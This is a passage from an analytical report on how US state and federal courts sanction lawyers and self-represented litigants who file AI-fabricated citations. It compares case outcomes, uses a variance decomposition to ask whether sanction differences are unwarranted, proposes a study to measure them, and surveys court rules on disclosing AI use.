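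A federal judge in Oregon also used the formula to fine a lawyer $15,500, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and awarded legal fees, which Oregon's appeal judges had not done in *Ringo*.

### Lawyers who carried on after a warning

The 23 fabricated cases in *LeTennier*, the New York foreclosure appeal, were spread across several filings. Joshua Douglass's opening brief cited six. The bank's lawyers pointed them out and asked for sanctions, and Douglass cited more fake cases in opposing the request. His reply brief called the citations "a serious error" but corrected nothing, and two letters he submitted afterward contained more. More than half of the fake cases came after he knew about the problem. The judges then found others in an earlier motion, which the court had granted in part before anyone noticed them.

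At oral argument Douglass reluctantly admitted using AI. He estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate and maintained that the fake ones were not "germane" to the appeal. The court fined him $5,000 for the fabrications and $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. It also fined his client, Jean LeTennier, $2,500 for the frivolous appeal. LeTennier had filed repeated motions on an issue he had already lost, some of them without his lawyer. File data suggested that LeTennier may also have written papers that Douglass signed.

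The New York judges listed the factors they thought explained the wide spread of penalties around the country: how many fakes there were, whether they included quotations, whether the filer continued after being put on notice, whether the filer admitted the error and showed remorse, and how far the fakes affected the case. This list is the closest thing to a general scale in the state decisions, but it doesn't show whether judges apply the factors evenly.

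New York trial judges have responded differently to lawyers who were not consistently truthful about using AI. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a recently qualified lawyer wrongly denied using AI, and her supervisor said he did not know how to use it. The judge fined each of them $1,000, ordered their firm to pay $8,000 in fees and expenses, and recommended training, but did not refer them for discipline. In *Idehen v. Stoute-Phillip*, a landlord's lawyer first said he had used Microsoft Copilot without reading the cases, then blamed malware and a hacked computer, then returned to his original account. The judge imposed a $1,000 fine and referred him for discipline.

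In August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the Florida Bar. Law360 reported the case under the headline *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

### Appeals lost because of the brief

Dismissal can punish a client who never saw the brief. In *Shayan*, the California court refused to dismiss the appeal for this kind of misconduct, reserving dismissal for "extreme situations" in which no lesser sanction would work. Other courts have ordered dismissal for such misconduct.

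Alabama's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in *Ibach v. Stewart*, a 2026 dispute over a trustee's duties, because of extensive hallucinations. The majority also imposed fines and referred the lawyer for discipline. According to the New York State Bar Association, other judges on the court thought this was too harsh. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes two cases in Oregon. The court dismissed one petition outright. In the other case, it fined a party $500 over legal arguments that nobody could verify in Oregon case law, but allowed a corrected filing.

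Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Prososki v. Regan*, a marital case, in March 2026 after finding at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations in a brief by Omaha lawyer Greg Lake, according to Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors 'Lacks Credibility'* (2026). Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports that some of the fabrications were quotations from statutes. At the hearing, Lake denied using AI. He told the justices that he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned, according to WYSU's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The justices did not believe him, struck the brief and referred him to the state's disciplinary counsel.

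The law-marketing site Divorce.law reports that the court temporarily suspended Lake on 16 April, that he later acknowledged "a grave error of judgment", and that 57 of the brief's 63 citations were defective. The court had earlier called the brief only "potentially AI-generated". Lake's admission confirmed that it was, which the judges had been unable to establish.

### Discipline and the word "knowingly"

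Conduct rules like New York's forbid only *knowing* false statements of law, so they seem not to cover a lawyer who believed a chatbot. The federal judge in Alabama who first sanctioned Matthew Reeves, in July 2025, said it was unclear whether the state's version of the rule covered Reeves.

While defending Alabama prison officials, Reeves added five citations from ChatGPT to two motions that a colleague had drafted. The other side challenged them a day after he filed the second motion. None of the five supported his points, and some of the cases did not exist. He admitted what he had done and apologised. The federal judge publicly reprimanded him, removed him from the case and referred him to the licensing authorities. Two days later he reported himself to every state where he held a licence.

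Four states disciplined a lawyer named Reeves over the same five citations. Texas agreed a public reprimand with him that named no specific rule. Tennessee censured him for lack of diligence, delay and general misconduct. Alabama's bar reprimanded him for incompetence, lack of candour and general misconduct. In May 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court added a fourth public rebuke in *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Oklahoma Bar Association v. Reeves* (2026). The outcomes were similar, partly because each authority worked from the same federal findings, but the authorities disagreed on which rules he broke.

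In Oklahoma, Reeves argued that he had not known the citations were false. The justices said a court may infer knowledge from the circumstances. Reeves's firm required written permission to use ChatGPT for research and had warned its lawyers that such systems could produce convincing errors. He knew of the policy, and he knew that he had ignored it and checked none of the citations. The court held that a lawyer who knowingly uses AI to generate citations, and knowingly fails to verify them before filing, has knowingly made a false statement.

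Nebraska's court had reached the same conclusion two months earlier. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, a page in an online tracker, quotes the court's view that "conscious avoidance" or a failure to verify is enough to break the candour rule, whether or not the lawyer used AI. Judge Castel had also used the phrase "conscious avoidance" in *Mata*, but he needed misleading statements as well to find bad faith. Under the Oklahoma and Nebraska decisions, citing a case without reading it can break the rule by itself, so disciplinary bodies in those states have less to prove.

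A public reprimand is a common result for a first offence. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ward* (February 2026), the Arkansas Supreme Court publicly reprimanded Dana McClain, an attorney ad litem appointed to represent a child. Her filing in an urgent matter contained AI-generated case law and statutes, including a quotation that the court could not trace to any case. *Attorney reprimanded for AI-fabricated information in court filing* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that Iowa's disciplinary board reprimanded Cathleen Siebrecht over false citations in a brief.

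### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

The cases described so far concerned false statements about the law, which a judge can check in a database, but in *State v. Sandoval* the New Mexico Supreme Court found false statements about the facts. Oscar Renee Sandoval had received a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. His new lawyer for the appeal, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. He told the justices he had expected "a bulletproof summary". Aarons's main brief then described invented police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. One invented detail was that the gunman had worn dark pants and a white shirt.

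This error is harder to catch than a fake citation because a reader must compare the brief with the trial record, which is much less accessible than a published decision. The error could also mislead an appeals court about whether a conviction was sound.

At a hearing on 21 August 2026, one justice asked Aarons whether he followed the news at all. The court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the disciplinary board, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Courts usually use contempt to punish people who disobey an order, but here the justices used it to punish Aarons for failing to verify the brief. They wrote that he had shown no remorse and no concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. A public defender took over the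 appeal, which was still pending in September, so Sandoval, unlike the Nebraska client, had not lost his case because of the brief.

### Indefinite suspension in Ohio

On 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously and indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. This is the heaviest penalty in any of these cases, but most of the complaint against her had nothing to do with AI. The complaint covered five client matters, according to *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) from Court News Ohio, the court's news service. In one, a couple won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. She owed more than $647,000 in all.

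The AI errors arose in a suit against the city of Cleveland that moved from state to federal court. Wilson's brief cited four cases that did not exist and misrepresented seven others. The federal judge ordered her to produce the four cases or explain why she could not, and she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other cases with similar names or details. She did not admit that she had used AI or that she could not find the four cases until the judge questioned her.

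The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She arranged to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing the following March. She had also not given the state trial court a copy of the order, as the judge required. The disciplinary board found that she had made an unsupported legal argument and knowingly disobeyed a court. Her suspension reflects years of neglected clients and ignored orders as well as the false brief, so it doesn't show what penalty Ohio would impose for four invented cases alone.

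### The main decisions side by side

The table lists outcomes roughly from lightest to heaviest. The errors in the Reeves and Wilson cases occurred in federal court, and state authorities then imposed the discipline.

| Court and case | Errors | Candour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Court of Appeals, *Al-Hamim* (self-represented) | Several invented cases | Admitted using AI | Warning |
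| California Court of Appeal, *Alvarez* | 1 invented case, 2 misrepresented | Admitted not verifying | $1,500 |
| California Court of Appeal, *Schlichter* | 4 invented cases | Blamed clerical error; judges disbelieved him | $1,750; State Bar notified |
| Oregon Court of Appeals, *Ringo* | 2 invented citations, 1 false statement of law | Apologised without a clear explanation | $2,000; new brief allowed |
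| California Court of Appeal, *Quinteros* | 8 false quotations, plus invented and misrepresented cases | Firm apologised; contract lawyer denied using AI | $6,000 upheld |
| California Court of Appeal, *Shayan* | At least 10 false quotations; remarks from another case | Denied using AI; blamed staff process | $7,500; brief struck; State Bar notified |
| New York Appellate Division, *LeTennier* | At least 23 invented cases | Admitted using AI at argument; kept filing fakes after notice | $7,500 for lawyer, $2,500 for client |
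| California Court of Appeal, *Noland* | 21 false quotations in opening brief, more in reply | Admitted using AI; remorseful | $10,000; State Bar notified |
| Oregon Court of Appeals, *Doiban* | 15 invented citations, 9 false quotations | Minimised the problem until the hearing | $10,000, reduced from $16,500 |
| Florida appeal court, August 2026 | At least 46 hallucinations | Unapologetic | Fine; referral to Florida Bar |
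| Oklahoma Supreme Court, *Reeves* | 5 false citations | Admitted using AI; reported himself | Public reprimand |
| New Mexico Supreme Court, *Sandoval* | Invented witnesses and police testimony | Admitted using AI; justices saw no remorse | Contempt; $5,000; disciplinary referral |
| Nebraska Supreme Court, *Prososki* | At least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations | Denied using AI, later admitted it | Appeal dismissed; referral; temporary suspension |
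| Ohio Supreme Court, Wilson | 4 invented cases, 7 misrepresented | Admitted using AI only under questioning | Indefinite suspension, also for other violations |

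## When a difference between sanctions is an inconsistency

Karlen and Al-Hamim both represented themselves on appeal, but Missouri imposed a $10,000 penalty on Karlen while Colorado gave Al-Hamim a warning. Karlen had cited 22 invented cases, and Al-Hamim's judges were facing the problem for the first time. Facts like these may justify part of the gap. Any part they don't justify is an unwarranted disparity, meaning a difference in outcome that does not come from facts that ought to matter.

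### Which facts ought to matter

The list in *LeTennier*, the New York foreclosure appeal, covers most of the facts that courts treat as relevant, from the number of fake cases to the filer's honesty about them. Few people would object to any of these, since a brief with twenty invented cases takes longer to check than a brief with one, and a lawyer who lies about them also wastes a hearing.

Whether the filer is a lawyer is harder to weigh. *Guo v. Meade Motorcars, L.L.C* (Sulek, 2026), an Ohio appeal court decision, repeats the state's rule that self-represented people must meet the same standard as people with lawyers. Judge Lott of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal saw reasons to treat self-represented people more leniently and reasons to treat them less leniently, according to *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, an article by the Florida law firm RumbergerKirk. He wrote that they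 are less blameworthy because they have little experience of litigation and cannot tell why a chatbot's answer might be wrong, but that chatbot text costs almost nothing to produce, so they can file a great deal of it, and the court and the other side then spend longer on it than on an ordinary lay appeal.

Also in Florida, the Sixth District differed from most courts in an April 2026 opinion on FindLaw, where it applied the reasoning it had developed for a self-represented woman in full to a lawyer.

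The same fine can also punish some filers more than others, since $1,000 may be trivial to a law firm but a month's rent to a tenant. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what deterrence requires, which gives a judge a reason to ask what the filer can afford.

Sanctions can differ because the law differs. If one state punishes carelessness and its neighbour punishes only bad faith, two lawyers who made the same mistake will be treated differently even though both judges applied their rules correctly. One can criticise either state's rule, but states are entitled to choose different ones. That does not justify different sanctions from two judges who apply the same rule to the same facts.

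### Harsher judges and judges with different priorities

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. It separates level noise, which arises because some judges are harsher on average, from pattern noise, which arises because judges weigh the same facts differently. One of its main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges set sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The two kinds of noise were about equally large.

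Suppose three judges each have to fine the same two lawyers. Ward cited five fabricated cases and admitted it at once, while Dunn cited one and denied it for months.

| | Ward | Dunn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Judge B | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Judge C | $1,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 |

Judge A's sanctions are $1,000 higher than Judge B's for both lawyers, so the two judges differ only in overall severity, which is called level noise. Judges A and C would rank equally for harshness because their average sanctions are the same, but they disagree about which lawyer behaved worse. Judge A mainly considers the number of errors, while Judge C considers honesty.

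A published schedule of fines helps most with level noise. Oregon's would bring Judge A's and Judge B's sanctions closer together. It has no entry for lying to the court, so it would settle the disagreement between Judges A and C only by ignoring honesty. Oregon judges also departed from the schedule in Ghiorso's case.

### Nine appeals from one week

Between 20 and 27 May 2026, Charlotin recorded nine decisions by state appeal courts about self-represented people. This count excludes one Delaware decision because its label doesn't make clear which court issued it. The last column roughly scores the severity of each response, with 0 for no recorded response, 1 for a warning or admonishment, 2 for a payment, and 3 for a limit on future filings.

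| Case and state | Fabricated | Other errors | Recorded outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *City of Shaker Heights v. Thompson*, Ohio | 2 | 1 misrepresented | None | 0 |
| *Simmons v. Islam*, Tennessee | 1 | 1 misrepresented | None | 0 |
| *A.T.W. v. Commonwealth*, Kentucky | 1 | 1 false quotation | None | 0 |
| *Dorsey v. Livramento*, Maryland | 6 | 1 misrepresented | Warning | 1 |
| *Hunter-Bey v. Cleveland*, Ohio | 1 | 2 misrepresented | Admonishment | 1 |
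| *Kalonji v. State*, Indiana | 2 | 1 false quotation, 1 misrepresented | Admonishment | 1 |
| *Christ Apostolic Temple v. Sinegal*, Iowa | 1 | 1 misrepresented | Admonishment | 1 |
| *Guo v. Meade Motorcars*, Ohio | 5 | None | $100 | 2 |
| *Avery v. Beauzil*, Florida | 1 | 1 misrepresented | Barred from filing without a lawyer | 3 |

Seven of the nine people were only warned or criticized. The sanctions look arbitrary because Avery lost the right to file on his own over one fabricated rule, while Dorsey cited six fabricated cases and got a warning. The opinions and reports behind the entries change that impression considerably.

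Xingkui Guo, a college professor in Tennessee, bought a 1999 Lexus from an Ohio dealer without seeing it and thought it much worse than advertised. He sued in Tennessee, the dealer did not appear, and he won $9,851 by default. When he tried to collect in Ohio, the dealer objected that Tennessee's courts had no power over it. Guo answered that only a Tennessee court could hear that objection, and cited *Davis v. Davis*. The dealer's lawyer could not find that case, even with a law librarian's help. The lawyer also could not find three other cases Guo relied on, and asked for sanctions.

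Guo replied that all four were "readily accessible to any attorney who exercises due diligence", and asked the judge to sanction the dealer's lawyer instead. The judge ruled for the dealer on jurisdiction. Six days later Guo challenged that ruling, citing a fifth case that the appeal judges could not find either. In August 2025 the trial judge found that Guo had "simply made them up" and ordered him to pay the dealer $100. Guo later blamed DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and the difficulty of doing research from China. He also said that he had corrected the error promptly, but Sulek pointed out that he had done the opposite.

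The $100 in Charlotin's table is therefore a trial judge's decision from nine months before the date of the entry. Guo did not appeal it in time and appealed only the judge's refusal to cancel it, so the appeal court did not have to decide whether the amount was right. The count of five fabrications is also a simplification, because some of the cases exist under other citations, but without the words Guo quoted or the holdings he claimed. Guo concealed and repeated his errors, which would place him among the worse offenders under *LeTennier*'s list, yet he paid only $20 for each false case. Karlen, also a layman, paid about $450 for each of his. If there is an unwarranted disparity among these cases, it is more likely to be between Guo and Karlen than between Guo and Dorsey.

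The single fabricated rule in the entry does not explain the bar that the Florida judges imposed on Avery. *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (Perez, 2026) described several filings with misleading arguments and false citations. The panel also said that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gave Avery no right to use AI. A later Florida opinion, *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), summarised the bar as "due in part" to AI hallucinations, so they were not the only reason.

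The sanction was also heavier than it appears from the entry. RumbergerKirk reports that Avery had to find a lawyer to appear in his pending cases or face their dismissal. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may lose the appeals as a result.

The date mattered too. In December 2025, the same court wrote about a self-represented man's "phantom authority" in a case that he won (Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal, *Shiloh Friend v. Carlos Serpa, Jr*, 2025). In March 2026, it admonished another self-represented litigant, and *Fla. Appeals Panel Turns Poetic In Warning About AI Misuse* (Arnold, 2026) reported that the judges made their point with an AI-generated limerick. The court barred Avery in May. In July, a panel in West Palm Beach, where the court sits, ordered another self-represented woman to explain why it should not bar her too (Mealey's, 2026, *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And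 Costs Award*).

A court that grows stricter as the problem spreads will treat early and late offenders differently, which may be justified because later offenders have had more warning. But growing strictness does not explain the differences across Florida. According to RumbergerKirk, the Third District dismissed a self-represented man's appeals and barred him from filing without a lawyer in 2024, more than a year before the Fourth District's mild remarks about Serpa.

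**Dorsey and Thompson.** Maryland Courts' *Unreported Opinions Index* lists Dorsey's case among opinions that nobody may cite as precedent, so her warning reaches few other people and does not set a penalty for the next person. When a lawyer filed fictitious cases in *Mezu v. Mezu*, the same court published its decision as precedent and referred the lawyer to the state's disciplinary body. Judge Graeff based the referral on "the nature and severity of the conduct", a ground that could also apply to six fabrications. The court could not have referred Dorsey, who has no law licence.

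For Thompson, a blank in the outcome column can mean that the judges considered the citations and chose not to act, or that they ignored them and decided the appeal on other grounds. On the same day, the same Ohio court admonished Isaiah Hunter-Bey, whose public records suit failed because he had not followed the statutory procedure (Ohio Court of Appeals, *Hunter-Bey v. Cleveland Law Dept*, 2026). Thompson's case is titled as a city against a named person, which is usual for a local prosecution in Ohio, so he may have been defending himself against a criminal charge, and judges may hesitate to add a penalty to a conviction. In four of the nine appeals the opponent was a city or a state, and none of those four ended in a payment. Guo paid because a private opponent asked for sanctions.

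### Measuring the unexplained part

Let *S* be the severity of the response in a case and *X* the facts that someone has recorded about it. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, divides the spread of outcomes in two:

Var(*S*) = Var(E[*S* | *X*]) + E[Var(*S* | *X*)]

Var(*S*) is the variance of the severity scores, their average squared distance from the mean. E[*S* | *X*] is the average severity among cases with the same recorded facts, so the first term on the right measures how much that average differs between sets of facts. The second term is the average variance among cases with the same recorded facts. It would be zero if judges always imposed equally severe sanctions in such cases.

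The nine appeals have an average score of 1 and a variance of 0.89. Let *X* be whether Charlotin counted one fabrication or more than one. The average score is 1 both for the five people with one fabrication and for the four with more, so the first term is zero and all of the variance falls into the second. The result is the same if *X* is instead whether a case had two errors of any kind or more than two. Based on the database alone, the number of errors explains none of the variance in scores.

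Whether the filer persisted after notice or gave the judges some other reason for a sanction is a fact from outside the database, and adding it changes the result. Guo persisted, and Avery's bar was only partly about hallucinations. If the other seven did neither, Guo and Avery average 2.5 and the rest average 0.57. The first term then rises to 0.64, which is 72% of the variance, and the second falls to 0.25. The 72% has little value as an estimate, because it rests on nine cases, an arbitrary scale, an assumption about seven people and a fact chosen after the outcomes were known. But it shows how strongly one missing fact can affect the answer.

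The effect has a definite direction. If *Z* stands for the relevant facts that nobody recorded, the second term itself divides in two:

E[Var(*S* | *X*)] = E[Var(*S* | *X*, *Z*)] + E[Var(E[*S* | *X*, *Z*] | *X*)]

The first part is the spread that would remain if the analyst knew everything relevant. The second is legitimate variation that an analyst who knows only *X* would mistake for disparity. A variance cannot be negative, so a missing relevant fact can only raise the apparent disparity or leave it unchanged. Recording facts roughly usually has the same effect. Most entries in Charlotin's May list, for example, give a count of one for each kind of error, and the "1" for Avery covers what Perez reported as more than one false citation.

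An analyst can make the opposite mistake by including in *X* a fact that ought not to matter, such as the judge's name. This would count level noise as explained variation and make the courts look fair. The calculation cannot show that a system is fair until someone has justified the choice of facts.

### Two readings of the lawyers' cases

Federal courts offer a better test of consistency than state courts because they apply one written rule. Rodriguez called their approach inconsistent based on a survey in which fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500 and courts awarded legal fees in a limited number of cases. But a range only describes Var(*S*). Judges who agreed about everything would still produce a wide range of fines if some lawyers had behaved far worse than others.

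His evidence on fault is stronger. Some judges declined to sanction lawyers who had used fake cases unwittingly, while many others held that even unintentional use clearly breaks the rule. In one of his examples of restraint, *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, cited three nonexistent cases that Cohen had found with Google's chatbot. The judge, who sat in the same Manhattan court as Judge Castel, also looked for bad faith but did not find it. Castel had found it in *Mata* because the lawyers there misled him. The two decisions look consistent, but both are inconsistent with decisions by judges elsewhere who fine lawyers for carelessness under the same words of Rule 11.

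Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, found a more consistent pattern. He reviewed what lawyers did after learning of the error in 100 of the latest resolved American cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. Nearly every incident with a highly material error ended in a serious consequence. Serious consequences were much more common when the lawyer gave misleading explanations, blamed someone else, repeated the misconduct or added new inaccuracies, and much less common when the lawyer admitted the error promptly.

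Feldman and Rodriguez can both be right. Feldman found that average severity varies with candour and the gravity of the error, which is the first term of the identity. Rodriguez's complaint is about the second term, how much sanctions differ between equally candid lawyers with equally bad briefs, and Feldman's result does not settle that. Neither gives a figure for it.

There is also reason to treat Feldman's pattern with some caution, because most of what is known about a lawyer's candour comes from the order that imposed the sanction. A judge who imposes a heavy penalty has good reason to describe the lawyer's evasions at length, while a judge who lets the matter go may not mention them. Candour would then seem to explain the penalty partly because the judge's choice of penalty affected how the order described the lawyer's candour. The four California appeals are a mild counterexample,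 since the fines there followed the number of errors more closely than the lawyers' honesty.

A database can also make two lawyers look alike when they may not be. On 21 May 2026, Charlotin recorded two federal decisions about lawyers who had used ChatGPT. The lawyer in California had cited three fabricated cases and received no sanction "in circumstances". The lawyer in Alabama had filed four false quotations, lost the right to appear in that court for six months, and was referred to the bar. The table has no column for the circumstances that persuaded the Californian judge.

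### Two judges, one set of facts

When two judges consider the same case, unrecorded facts cannot explain a difference between the sanctions they favor. Such cases occasionally arise in federal trial courts, where a magistrate judge may recommend a sanction before a district judge decides.

In the *HoosierVac* case in Indiana, the magistrate judge proposed a $15,000 fine for a lawyer who had filed three briefs citing nonexistent cases, and the district judge imposed $6,000. In the same court, a lawyer in *Davis v. Marion County Juvenile Detention Center* paid $2,000 for two fabricated cases after a magistrate judge had suggested more, according to Charlotin's May entries. The two-and-a-half-fold gap in *HoosierVac* is large for a single case, although the comparison is imperfect because the district judge decides later, with the magistrate judge's reasons available, and the lawyer can make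 amends in between.

In 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, split over whether a reminder was enough or the conduct called for sanctions. The judges had the same briefs and applied the same rules on the same date. One split panel is not enough to tell how common such disagreements are, or to separate level noise from pattern noise, which would require comparing the same judges over several cases. It does show that some of the variation in sanctions comes from differences between judges rather than between cases.

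Other large differences are smaller than they look. In a federal case in Oregon, the losing side had to pay about $110,000, eleven times Ghiorso's penalty in the state's own appeal court and far above the top of Rodriguez's range. Only $15,500 of that was a fine, calculated from the state court's schedule of fines. Under the same schedule, Ghiorso's fine had come to $16,500 or more, so the judges started within about $1,000 of each other. The rest was mainly the other side's legal fees, which depend on how much the opponent spent, whether the opponent asked for them and, as in *Noland*, whether the opponent had reported the errors.

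A tracker that combines fines and fees in one column makes judges in larger lawsuits look more severe. One May entry lists a $22,749 penalty against a lawyer in an Oklahoma divorce case, most of it apparently costs.

A federal judge in New York did not fine a lawyer who had recently been bereaved, and Oregon's presiding judge mentioned Ghiorso's poor health when the court reduced his penalty. A researcher whose data left out grief and illness would see unexplained leniency in both cases. Whether these circumstances should matter is debatable. They make a mistake more forgivable, but they don't reduce the work it causes other people, and a lawyer who keeps them private gets no leniency.

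### Carelessness and bad faith

California and the federal court in Manhattan would probably treat the same honest mistake in opposite ways. The judges in *Noland* fined Mostafavi although they accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone. A Manhattan judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing a sanction. On the facts accepted in *Noland*, that judge might not have fined Mostafavi for his citations, though his appeal was frivolous for other reasons.

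The standard also affects how much a lawyer's candour matters. Under California's approach, the breach is complete once the lawyer has filed without checking, and an apology can only reduce the sanction. Under a bad-faith test, what the lawyer says afterwards may decide whether there is any sanction at all, because a lie is the easiest evidence of bad faith to find. Judges under the two standards would seem to have different priorities, when they are following different rules. This difference in rules may partly explain why California's fines track the number of errors.

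Ohio's approach is closer to California's. Guo argued that his conduct had not been wilful, but the appeal court said he had a duty to verify the cases he cited. It also cited the inherent authority of Ohio's courts, which is evidently broader than that of federal courts.

One difference within the Manhattan court's own rules is hard to defend. The bad-faith test applies only when the judge starts the process, so two equally careless lawyers can face different tests because only one had an opponent who filed a motion. Jessica Gunder, a law professor whose 2024 article Rodriguez discusses, expected courts to sanction fake citations only when the filer had lied or ignored obvious facts. Many judges have sanctioned less serious conduct, but not all could. Rodriguez proposes removing the bad-faith requirement when judges start the process, which would end this disparity but punish more honest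 mistakes.

### A study that could measure it for the states

Charlotin's list has too few state decisions for measuring unwarranted disparity, and few judges appear in it more than once. Measuring that disparity would require two kinds of new data.

The first would come from real files. Researchers would choose perhaps ten states whose appeals courts publish full briefs, including some that punish carelessness and some that punish only bad faith. They would draw briefs at random, check the citations with software like that of Liu and colleagues, and have two lawyers confirm each error by hand. Starting with briefs would include cases that trackers miss because nobody noticed the error or the judge didn't mention it.

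Coders would then record the facts from the briefs, letters and hearing transcripts without seeing the sanctions order, so they would not rely on the judge's own account of the filer's candour. They would need the number and kind of errors, whether the filer had legal training, what the filer said and when, earlier warnings, the opponent's costs, other misconduct, any illness or bereavement, the legal standard and the date.

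Severity needs several measures because no single scale can rank all the responses. A federal magistrate judge in Florida ordered a self-represented plaintiff to do ten hours of community service for 11 fake citations (*Community Service Ordered For Pro Se Plaintiff's Use Of AI, Fake Cites*, Mealey's, 2025). A federal judge in Ohio combined a $1,500 penalty, dismissal and limits on filing, but the man had also repeatedly failed to appear (*Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant*, Mealey's, 2025). Rebukes, fines, fees, filing limits, lost cases and disciplinary referrals should each have their own column.

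A simple model for each measure, for case *c* before judge *j* in state *s*, would be:

*S* = *m* + *b*·*X*<sub>c</sub> + *u*<sub>s</sub> + *v*<sub>j</sub> + *w*<sub>j</sub>·*X*<sub>c</sub> + *e*

Here *m* is the overall average and *b* is the weight that judges in general give to the facts. The difference between states is *u*, *v* is how much harsher one judge is than others in the same state, and *w* is how far that judge's weights depart from *b*. The spread of *v* measures level noise and the spread of *w* measures pattern noise. Everything else, including unrecorded facts, is in *e*, which therefore gives only an upper limit on any further disparity.

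Researchers can compare judges more reliably when a court assigns cases at random. Each judge then receives the same mix of cases, apart from chance, so a lasting difference between two judges' average sanctions cannot come from the facts of their cases, recorded or not. Random assignment does not help with comparisons between states, because Ohio cases are never assigned to Florida judges.

The second kind of data, which would fill that gap, would come from sending the same imaginary files to judges in every state, as in the 1981 sentencing study. The 16 files would cover every combination of four facts: one fabricated case or ten, a lawyer or a lay person, an admission or a denial, and a previous warning or none. If 60 judges each decided all 16, they would produce 960 decisions, nearly three times as many as Charlotin's state list held in June. *X* would include all the relevant facts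 by construction, so the second term of the identity would contain only disparity. Sending the judges two of the files again some months later would show how often a judge decides the same file differently.

Judges who volunteer to sanction identical files may be more careful than their colleagues, and it is easier to punish someone on paper than in person at a hearing. Comparing the results with real cases would help check for both problems. If most of the variation on identical files were between judges in the same state, copying another state's rule would do little for consistency, and guidance on how to weigh errors against candour would do more. If most of it were between states that apply different standards of fault, rule-makers would need to address the inconsistency.

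## Standing orders and court rules

Judges can punish a fabricated citation under rules that predate chatbots, but many courts have also written rules about AI itself. The earliest were mostly standing orders, which are instructions that a judge or court applies to every case before it. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, a 2023 article in *Judicature*, quotes one that Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Chicago, issued that June. It required anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting to disclose it, name the tool and explain how they had used it. State judges issued similar orders for individual courtrooms or counties.

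In 2026 Florida, New York and California adopted different statewide positions on whether filers should have to tell the court that they used AI. Florida forbids its courts to require disclosure, New York discourages its judges from requiring it, and California will require it of lawyers from 1 January 2027.

### Five kinds of rule

Reminders restate duties that filers already have. Disclosure rules require filers to report their use of AI, and certification rules require them to vouch for their citations, regardless of how they found them. Some rules limit or ban the use of AI, and others govern judges and court employees.

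| Kind | State example | Key words | In force | Applies to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | New York, Part 161 policy | "duties and responsibilities already apply to all submissions" | 1 June 2026 | Lawyers and parties | Existing sanctions |
| Disclosure | California, Senate Bill 574 | "Disclose the use of generative artificial intelligence to the court" | 1 January 2027 | Lawyers | Professional discipline |
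| Certification | Florida, rule 2.515 | "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" | 15 June 2026 | Everyone who signs a filing | From reprimand to dismissal |
| Limit | California, Senate Bill 574 | "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence" | 1 January 2027 | Lawyers | Professional discipline |
| Judges and staff | California, rule 10.430 | "take reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate" | 1 September 2025 | Staff, and judges when not deciding cases | None stated |

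One judge's rules can combine several kinds of requirement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes the rules of Justice Peter Weinmann, a state trial judge. A filer must name the AI program used, identify the part of the filing that contains AI-generated material and certify that the material is accurate.

Outright bans are rare. California's bill sets a milder limit on what lawyers may delegate to AI, and it does not define "delegate". *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the limit as stopping lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs. Mostafavi, the lawyer in *Noland*, might not have broken it, because he wrote his own drafts and had ChatGPT improve them.

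### Florida replaces its local orders

By early 2026, several of Florida's trial court circuits had written their own AI rules. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026) covered four counties and applied to both lawyers and self-represented litigants. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida (2026) justified its order partly by quoting an appeals court's complaint that judges should not have to work out whether cited cases exist.

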